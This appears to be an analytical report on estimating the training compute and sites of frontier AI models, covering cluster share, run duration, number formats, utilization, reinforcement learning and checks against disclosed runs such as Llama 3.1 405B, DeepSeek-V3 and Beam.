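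Applying the timing test too strictly could wrongly exclude Abilene. Infobae says the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page, estimates that training started around January 2026 and pretraining ended around July, which is much longer. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If the run ended 30 to 60 days earlier, Infobae's figures put its start between early March and early May.

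Abilene probably had only two buildings running for most of that time. Epoch AI's April review estimated 0.6 GW, or about four buildings, but Epoch later moved that milestone to late May. Crusoe says each building holds up to 50,000 GPUs, so two would hold at most 100,000, and OpenAI was also using the site for GPT-5.5. If Astra needed more than 100,000 GPUs from its first day, most of the possible start dates were probably too early for Abilene.

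This mismatch could have arisen because OpenAI began with fewer chips and added more as buildings opened, or because the main run started later than these estimates suggest. IntuitionLabs, citing Epoch AI's tracker, reports that four of the eight buildings were operating by mid-2026. Those four could hold about 200,000 GPUs, enough for Astra and other work. Because OpenAI has confirmed the site, the mismatch is more reason to doubt the estimated dates than the training location.

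Other statements about Astra concern inference and don't confirm where the model was trained. Nvidia's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that a fast version runs on Blackwell GPUs, which it could do at any site that has them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says customers can also use the model through Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service. That availability isn't a reason to add Microsoft's and Amazon's data centers to the list of training sites.

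OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The releases were 75 days apart, which is less than the shortest estimate for Astra's training run. The new model may build on Astra, in which case at least some of the training behind it took place at Abilene. OpenAI could equally have trained it in parallel on another cluster, such as one of the Fairwater sites. Abilene is the best candidate, but the shared name isn't enough to confirm it.

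Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the model then took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives its score as 65). TecAdmin reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so evidence about the hardware for one applies to the other. The models' knowledge extends to June 2026, so some of the training must have happened between June and early November, though earlier stages could have begun long before.

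Amazon's New Carlisle campus fits those dates well. Anthropic is its known user, and the site is easily large enough. But Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google and could have trained Fable 5.2 on those. Colossus 1 is a weaker candidate because Anthropic rents it for inference. If Anthropic said it had trained the model on Trainium, the case for New Carlisle would be much stronger.

Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, having released the first earlier in the fall. Google certainly has access to its own campuses, so access doesn't narrow the search. Google Pryor (North) has the most computing capacity, but the clusters around Omaha and Columbus are also candidates. Google has trained models across data centers before, so quite possibly several sites took part. An analyst could reasonably assume that Google used TPUs, but choosing one campus would be a guess.

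Colossus 2 is the obvious candidate for xAI's latest Grok models, because SpaceX has rented out Colossus 1 and promotes Colossus 2 as a training cluster. Colossus 2 has had more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs since October 2025, so it also passes the timing and size tests for a model released in the second half of 2026. It remains unclear how much of the site xAI had to itself, since SpaceX also sells computing capacity to other companies.

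## How much of a cluster's capacity one training run uses

Between 2019 and 2025, the largest clusters owned by companies had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. An analyst who has matched a model to a site therefore can't assume that the developer used the whole site at full speed. To measure the gap, Pilz and colleagues calculated the peak speed that each run needed and compared it with the fastest clusters of the time:

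**performance needed = training compute ÷ (duration in seconds × 0.4)**

The 0.4 is an assumed utilization of 40 percent. By this formula, the earlier hypothetical run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 51,000 H100e. At the tenfold ratio, the largest cluster of the time would have had about 505,000. The formula counts only the final run's training compute, so any experiments on the same cluster appear as part of the gap.

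### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap arises because Pilz and colleagues rated each cluster by its fastest speed with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, as their data on training runs didn't distinguish between formats. They acknowledge that developers rarely trained with 8-bit numbers in the early 2020s, even on chips that supported them. If a run used 16-bit numbers on a cluster rated at 8 bits, a tenfold gap is really fivefold, and the run needed 20 percent of the chips instead of 10. If its utilization was also 30 percent instead of 40, it needed about 27 percent of the chips.

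The comparison also mixes companies, since the owner of the largest cluster may not have trained the largest model. Sometimes one company does both, as xAI did with Colossus and Grok-3, which comes first on the study's list of the largest runs. But a developer's run can be much closer in size to its own cluster than to the industry's largest. If Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on one of its two clusters of 24,576 H100s, the run's 16,000 chips were 65 percent of that cluster.

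Missing data could change the result in either direction. The dataset may be missing larger clusters, but secretive developers may have done larger runs than anyone has recorded.

The gap between the largest clusters and the largest runs may also have been shrinking. The performance needed for the largest runs grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the performance of the largest clusters grew by a factor of 3.0. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but if it is real, the gap would have halved in six years. Given the tenfold figure, an analyst can't assume that a run used all of a cluster's capacity. Estimating a particular run requires considering the number of chips, the duration, the number format and the utilization separately.

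### Experiments, other models and customers

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D), which includes training, and $1.8 billion on inference. It based the estimate on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

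These figures are rough. The documents dated from September 2024, so they contained projections for the last quarter of that year. They also listed $1 billion of research computing as a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch's staff assumed two years, so they counted $2 billion. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending on computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released one quarter later. The available figures for Anthropic separate inference from other uses but don't show the cost of final runs.

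| Company and period | R&D computing | Final runs' share of R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Unknown | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | Unknown | $2.4 billion |

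The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which relied on reporting by The Information. The 2026 figures come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. The 2026 figure for R&D includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so it overstates research and training by an unknown amount. Even so, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's spending on computing.

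MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for about 12 percent of MiniMax's R&D spending. Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

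Final runs also tend to account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix bugs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 40 percent utilization and its other R&D work only 20 percent, final runs would have accounted for 9.6 percent of the spending but 17.5 percent of the operations.

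To estimate what share of a company's chips a run occupied, an analyst can divide the run's share of annual computing spending by the fraction of the year it lasted. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which gives a cost of roughly $390 million, or about 6 percent of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. At 122 days, the run lasted a third of a year, so it would have used about 17 percent of OpenAI's average capacity while it ran. Epoch's two estimates of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, give a similar result, since 63,000 H100s would be 12 to 16 percent of the total.

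A training run probably uses a larger share of a single site than of the developer's whole fleet, because the developer can put a large run on its best cluster and send experiments and customers' queries elsewhere. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, which is at least half of the roughly 200,000 that Abilene could hold in mid-2026. For a site used mainly for training, a reasonable range for one run's share is 20 to 100 percent.

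Judging by more recent budgets, a single run may now take a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. At the typical 2025 rental price of $3.30 an hour, 100,000 GB200s running for 120 days would cost about $950 million, or 2 percent of that budget. OpenAI trained other models during the year, so the share for all its final runs would be higher.

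Laboratories inside larger companies also share chips with the rest of the business. Epoch AI guesses that Meta's laboratory, like Google's, uses about half of its parent's computing capacity. Meta's laboratory competes for chips with the company's recommendation systems.

### How long a run lasts

Training runs for the largest language models lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year after 2020 (90 percent interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to an Epoch AI analysis of 38 models. A separate Epoch AI analysis starting from 2018 gave a median of 1.53. Longer runs have therefore contributed about a third of the growth in training compute without requiring additional chips.

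Run length can't grow forever, because a developer who commits to a long run gives up the chance to start later with better chips and methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Waiting a month costs a month of training, but makes each remaining month more productive. If productivity grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the total is proportional to:

**(deadline − start) × e^(g × start)**

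This is highest when the run lasts 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch's median estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. The combined rate, *g*, is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years. This is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median for the longest useful run. Epoch's interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If only hardware improved, the limit would be about 40 months.

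Developers can keep using their chips after the run ends, so they lose less by starting early than the formula implies. They can also add new chips partway through. Competition, however, encourages shorter runs, since a laboratory that trains for nine months may release its model after a rival's. The 8.6 months is better treated as a loose upper limit than as a prediction of how long developers will train.

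The trend and the limit would meet in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler cap of one year and puts the date around March 2029. It gives two intervals for that date, 2026 to 2036 in one place and February 2028 to November 2030 in another, so the date is very uncertain.

The trend implies runs of about seven months in late 2026, working backward from 8.6 months in May 2027. The limited evidence on individual models mostly points to shorter runs. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. For Astra, one unsourced report gives 90 to 120 days, while a commentator's timeline implies about six months of pretraining. A range of 90 to 210 days covers all of these estimates.

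A training run's duration is harder to define when a developer builds each model on the last one. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train a reused base model in the new model's total. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on Astra, the newer model's total would include compute used months earlier, perhaps on different hardware. Dividing that total by the length of the latest stage would greatly overstate the size of the cluster.

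### Number formats

The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which doubles an H100's peak throughput, has not been universal. Of the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu studied, only MiniMax-M2 was trained with 8-bit numbers, as far as the developers' statements show. Denain and Wu treated the others as 16-bit runs.

Their calculation for MiniMax-M2 also shows that the peak can be wrong. They used an 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. But they also write that the H800 has the same peak as the H100, whose 8-bit figure is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. With the higher figure, the model's estimated training cost would be about 24 percent lower.

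Training runs rarely use one number format throughout. Developers use shorter formats for the large matrix multiplications and longer ones where rounding errors would do more harm. Suppose a hypothetical run does 80 percent of its operations in 8 bits and the rest in 16, on chips that run 8-bit operations twice as fast. The chips could work at most 1.67 times as fast as with 16 bits throughout, so treating the whole run as 8-bit would overstate its peak speed by 20 percent.

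Older records can be even more ambiguous. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's dedicated matrix circuits. According to Epoch AI, the estimate of training compute could therefore vary by a factor of four.

Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit or 32-bit one. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits could therefore appear to double its training compute while using the same number of chips for the same time. Blackwell chips also support 4-bit numbers at higher speeds. If a developer used 4-bit numbers for much of a run, the number of operations could exceed an estimate based on the cluster's 8-bit peak.

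### Utilization

The usual utilization range of 30 to 50 percent is a convention based on earlier large runs. Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 of the models in its study of training trends. Across those models, utilization appeared to rise by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so it may not have improved at all.

Recent estimates for some chips are lower. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s, which spend more time waiting for data than H100s because they have less memory and network bandwidth. New generations of chips could have the same problem if their arithmetic speeds up more than their memory and networks do. Software matters too. Pilz and colleagues cite SemiAnalysis's finding that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite its higher peak speed.

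An analyst also has to match the utilization to the number format. In a hypothetical 16-bit run with 40 percent utilization, the chips spend 40 seconds of every 100 on arithmetic at full speed and 60 seconds waiting. If the developer switches to 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' peak speed, and the waiting time stays the same, the arithmetic takes 20 seconds and the whole job takes 80. The run is only 1.25 times as fast, and its utilization falls to 25 percent of the new peak. An analyst who combined the 8-bit peak with the old 40 percent would overstate the run's speed by 60 percent. The real speedup would usually be larger than in this example, because shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data to move.

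Utilization is likely to fall in very large runs because more chips must exchange more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, developers could not efficiently complete a three-month run larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, a run of that size would need about 3.2 million H100e. Abilene has roughly a third of that, so this limit doesn't yet explain low utilization at any single site.

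### Lost time

Large runs stop when a chip, cable or server fails. The developer then has to replace or bypass the faulty part, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since the save. The share of time lost is roughly:

**(restart time + half the time between saves) ÷ time between failures**

Training runs on more chips are interrupted more often, because any chip can interrupt the job. If each chip causes one failure every five years, a run on 1,000 chips will stop about every 44 hours, and a run on 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. If each run saves its progress every two minutes and takes three minutes to restart, the smaller run would lose about 0.2 percent of its time and the larger one about 15 percent. Developers of the largest runs therefore have a strong reason to save often, keep spare servers ready and design software that can continue without a failed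 part.

Developers rarely publish their failures, although Meta did for Llama 3.1. An allowance of 5 to 20 percent seems reasonable for a large run, but it is an assumption.

A utilization figure may already account for time lost to stops. Some developers calculate utilization only over the time the chips are training, while others calculate it over the whole run, including stops. If a run achieved 40 percent while training but lost 15 percent of its time, its utilization over the whole run was 34 percent. Reducing that figure by 15 percent again would count the lost time twice.

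Planned interruptions can last much longer than failures. A developer might stop for days to correct a problem in the data, or restart from a checkpoint made weeks earlier because the model had stopped improving. An outsider who knows only the start and end dates would count that time as training.

### How reinforcement learning changes the estimate

In pretraining, a model learns from text that already exists, so each chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own attempts at a task, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and it performs only about two operations with each parameter.

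An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token, so the chip would have to write about 295 attempts at once before arithmetic, rather than reading from memory, became the bottleneck. Each attempt also needs its own memory, so running that many at once is difficult when the attempts are long. Some attempts also finish much earlier than others, which may leave chips with less to do.

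Utilization as usually measured therefore falls, even if the chips are never idle. Denain and Wu assumed 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main description, though their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. Such low rates pull down the average for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning. If a cluster spends half its time on pretraining at 40 percent utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10 percent, its average is 25 percent, and reinforcement learning accounts for only a fifth of the operations.

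Outsiders who count operations from parameters and tokens can also miss the operations used to generate the attempts. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, and generating one takes about two. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the attempts, it generates four tokens for every one it trains on. Each token it keeps then requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter. The standard formula, with its factor of six, would leave out more than half of those operations.

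Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than pretraining because the chips that generate attempts need only an occasional updated copy of the model, rather than an exchange of gradients at every step. They send back text, which uses very little bandwidth. An 8-bit copy of a model with 671 billion parameters is about 0.67 terabytes. Sending one every ten minutes averages about 9 gigabits per second, less than a hundredth of the 1.1 terabits per second needed to exchange the same model's gradients every ten seconds.

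A developer could therefore generate attempts on older chips, at a distant site, or on inference servers when customer demand is low. The main training cluster's peak performance would then no longer limit the run's total compute, and evidence that a company uses a site for inference would not rule out its use in training.

How much this matters depends on the size of the reinforcement learning stage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining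 after eight months. Growth would then have to slow, because each further increase would require a similar increase in the whole compute budget.

Few developers disclose how they now divide computing between the two stages. An analyst might assume reinforcement learning takes anywhere from almost none to half of a run's chip-time, possibly more for models that specialize in long tasks.

### When a bigger fleet trained a smaller model

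Growth in a developer's hardware doesn't prove that its next model took more compute to train. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware fleet grew at least threefold over the year, but concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

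Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a much better investment than pretraining. In its example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, spending the same $2 million on post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

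That explains how OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that doing so would have required more experiments, more high-quality training tasks and more time. Each experiment costs more on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch isn't sure how much this influenced the decision.

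The conclusion applies only to the final run. Epoch projected that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. The comparison also depends on what counts as training. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, counting that work would raise GPT-5's total.

This case also casts doubt on a method that Epoch AI sometimes uses when a developer publishes almost nothing. Researchers fit a curve relating benchmark scores to training compute for well-documented models, then use it to estimate the compute behind the developer's model from its scores. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so a curve fitted to older models would probably assign GPT-5 more training compute than GPT-4.5, when it actually used less. Epoch recommends fitting the curve to models with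 similar algorithmic efficiency, but the efficiency of a new model is often unknown.

Other leading models followed a similar pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. The gap between the largest sites and the runs behind the best models may therefore have widened after the period that Pilz and colleagues studied.

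Epoch expected the slowdown to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The little that OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra supports this prediction. Epoch's chip and duration ranges for GPT-4.5 give 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. Under the same assumptions, a 90-day run on 100,000 GB200s would give about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra could still fall within GPT-4.5's range if OpenAI used fewer chips for part of the run or spent much of it on reinforcement learning at low utilization.

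### Which factor matters most

The table gives rough ranges for a frontier run in 2026 at a site whose chips and capacity are known. The last column shows the highest value in each range divided by the lowest, except for reinforcement learning and lost time, where it shows the effect on the total.

| Factor | Range | Main evidence | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Share of the site's chips | 20 to 100% | Past runs; OpenAI's count for Astra | 5 |
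| Duration | 90 to 210 days | Estimates for GPT-4.5 and Astra; long-term trend | 2.3 |
| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | A few developers' disclosures | 2 |
| Utilization in pretraining | 30 to 50% | Earlier large runs | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 to 50% of chip-time, at 10% utilization | Assumptions by Epoch's staff | 1.6 |
| Lost time | 5 to 20% | Assumption | 1.2 |

Setting every factor to its lowest value and then to its highest gives totals that differ by a factor of more than 70. But the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. If they are independent and the ranges are about equally reliable, the top of the combined range is about 8 times the bottom, or a factor of 2.8 either way from the middle.

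The share of the cluster's chips used for the run contributes the most uncertainty, about 60 percent of the total variance on a logarithmic scale. It is also the factor a developer could most easily resolve with a single number. If OpenAI disclosed exactly how many of Abilene's GPUs it used for Astra throughout the run, the remaining uncertainty would be a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

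## Full estimates tested against disclosed training runs

A few developers have published enough about a training run to test an outsider's estimate of it. An analyst can redo the estimate using only what was public before the developer published, then compare it with the developer's figures.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, outsiders knew that the company had two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and planned to buy about 350,000 H100s that year. They didn't know how many chips the model was trained on, or for how long. An analyst might reasonably have assumed a 90-day run with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a run on up to 16,384 chips.

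| Hardware the analyst assumes | H100s | Estimate | Estimate ÷ Meta's figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The chips Meta used | 16,384 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 |
| One whole cluster | 24,576 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.0 |
| Both clusters | 49,152 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.0 |
| Meta's planned fleet | 350,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 28 |

The estimate that assumes one whole cluster is too high by a factor of two. The number of chips is too high by a factor of 1.5, and the rest of the error comes from the duration and the utilization. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the model's total as 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. Dividing Meta's FLOP figure by those hours gives a utilization of 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak. The guesses of 90 days and 40 percent were therefore each about 15 percent too high.

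Meta measured a higher utilization, 38 to 43 percent, while the chips were training. Lost time accounts for some of the difference. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, though Meta spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. If all 16,384 chips were running throughout, that is one unexpected stop per chip every 5.8 years, close to the five years assumed in the earlier lost-time example. The GPU-hours may also include work that the FLOP figure leaves out.

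The paper also names the cluster, which Pilz and colleagues had been unable to do. Meta trained the 405B model on the cluster with an Ethernet-based network, and smaller Llama 3 models using InfiniBand, a rival technology. All 24,576 chips of the Ethernet cluster were in one building. Meta doesn't say why it left a third of them out of the run. One possible reason is that its software split the job into 8 × 16 × 128 parts, and doubling any of those numbers would have required 32,768 chips.

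Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, treats this as the largest run with a precise chip count at the time. Google had used more chips for Gemini Ultra but didn't report the details.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) in December 2024. It describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s and breaks down the GPU-hours by stage:

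| Stage | H800-hours | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

Many people found such a small cluster hard to believe. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of several types, 24 times as many as the run used. An analyst who assumed that all of them were H100s training DeepSeek-V3 for 54 days at 40 percent utilization would have estimated about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 28 times the estimate from parameter and token counts, which is only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the model activates just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

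Both hardware figures can be true. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours, so DeepSeek could have trained the model on a small part of its fleet and used the rest for experiments, other models and customers. Its more recent hardware also has several uses. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder said the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that these could plausibly handle most of the company's inference and much of its post-training, but that the allocation doesn't show where DeepSeek pretrained V4.

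DeepSeek's total covers only the "official training" and leaves out earlier research and test runs of architectures, algorithms and data. Cunningham estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing in a model's development. If that was true of DeepSeek-V3, the whole program took at least 14 million GPU-hours, enough to run 2,048 chips for more than nine months. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to produce training data for V3, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training probably don't include the computing used to develop R1.

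The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million has the same limits. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the number of GPU-hours by a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Buying 2,048 chips at Epoch's 2024 price range for the H100 would have cost $51 million to $66 million.

The evidence for DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours is fairly good, though not independent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure. The prediction shows that DeepSeek's figure is reasonable for a model of this design, but it relies on DeepSeek's description of the design. DeepSeek's staff gave the same count of 2,048 chips again in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which is consistent with their earlier account but doesn't independently confirm it.

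DeepSeek-V3 also shows how the number format affects an estimate, because DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who knew the chips and the length of the run, but assumed 40 percent utilization of the H100's 8-bit peak, would have overestimated total compute by a factor of 2.3. The run achieved only 17 percent of that peak. It achieved 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, the same as Llama 3.1 405B.

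### LongCat-2.0, a partial disclosure

Some developers disclose enough for a consistency check but not for a full test. The Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in 2026. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens, so training took at least 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the European threshold. The card describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" that ran for "millions of accelerator-days".

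Press reports said that Meituan used 50,000 Ascend 910C chips. Cunningham says Meituan disclosed the number, but XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says the company's official material includes neither the number nor the chip type, and traces both to Chinese media and guesses by the public.

The 910C is probably the wrong chip type, because it has 128 gigabytes of memory and Meituan said its chips had less than an H800, which has 80. Cunningham therefore suggests the older 910B, which has 64, or a similar Chinese chip. Assuming 30 percent utilization, he estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. That total roughly agrees with Meituan's "millions", but it doesn't confirm the cluster size, because half as many chips could have done the same work in twice the time.

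### Beam, a test from 2026

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, allows a much better test on current hardware. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 GPUs in 21.9 days. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An analyst who knew the chips and the dates would still have greatly overestimated Reflection's training compute. Reflection uses a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU, so assuming 40 percent utilization would give 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.1 times the true total. Assuming 30 percent, the bottom of the usual range, would still give 2.3 times the true total. Reflection trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, so an analyst who assumed 8-bit numbers would have roughly doubled these estimates.

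Reflection's own measurements explain most of the gap. While the job was running steadily, utilization was 21 percent. Including the slow periods after restarts, it averaged 18 percent. And only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept:

**6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77 × 1.89 million seconds = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is within 9 percent of the total calculated from parameters and tokens. The other 23 percent of the time included 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. The job also recovered from 103 interruptions. Training typically resumed in about 10 minutes, but took another 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of normal speed. Reflection fixed many of the problems before the last fifth of the run, and the share of useful time rose from 73 to 92 percent.

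Judging by other disclosed runs, Beam appears to be an extreme case, but not the only one below 30 percent. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller model, pretrained with 5.5 × 10²² FLOP over 235,000 A100-hours. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

| Run | Chip-hours | Training compute | Share of 16-bit peak | Error from assuming 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
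| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35% | 1.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2.7 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% | 1.2 times |
| EngGPT2, pretraining | 0.24 million (A100) | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP | 21% | 1.9 times |
| Beam, pretraining | 3.2 million (GB300) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13% | 3.1 times |

Beam and DeepSeek-V3 took almost the same training compute, yet Beam needed more chip-hours on chips with more than twice the 16-bit speed. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers explains some of the difference. The GB300 may also be harder to use at full capacity. Four runs are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that 40 percent utilization is optimistic as a default for an entire run. A richer laboratory may do better than Reflection.

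The reports also show why chip counts based on a building's equipment come out too high. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs. Beam's 6,144 GPUs therefore occupied 96 racks with 6,912 GPUs, 12.5 percent more than the run used. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a smaller cluster that kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve. EngGPT2's developers used "a maximum of" 512 chips over 23 days, but multiplying those two numbers overstates the GPU-hours by 20 percent because the run sometimes used fewer chips.

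Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7.1 million GPU-hours. That would be 69 percent of the GPU-hours for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, so the earlier range for reinforcement learning, up to half of a run's chip-time, is too narrow for some current models. Between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated attempts for every GPU that updated the model. An analyst who learned only that Reflection had used "10,500 GB300s" and applied that number to pretraining would have overstated the hardware for that stage by 70 percent.

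### Grok-3

xAI never published a comparable report for Grok-3, so the estimate of its training compute remains untested. Epoch AI lists it as the first model in its dataset to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts the total at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. One way to reproduce that number is to combine xAI's statements with the usual assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Colossus | Stated by xAI |
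| Chips | 100,000 H100s | Stated by Musk, for pretraining |
| Peak speed per chip | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Data sheet, but the 16-bit format is a guess |
| Utilization | 40% | Guess |
| Duration | 134 days | Worked backward from the total |

Epoch's staff may have used different inputs. A 134-day run would barely fit between the site's opening and the model's release, leaving about a month for any delay at the start and for testing.

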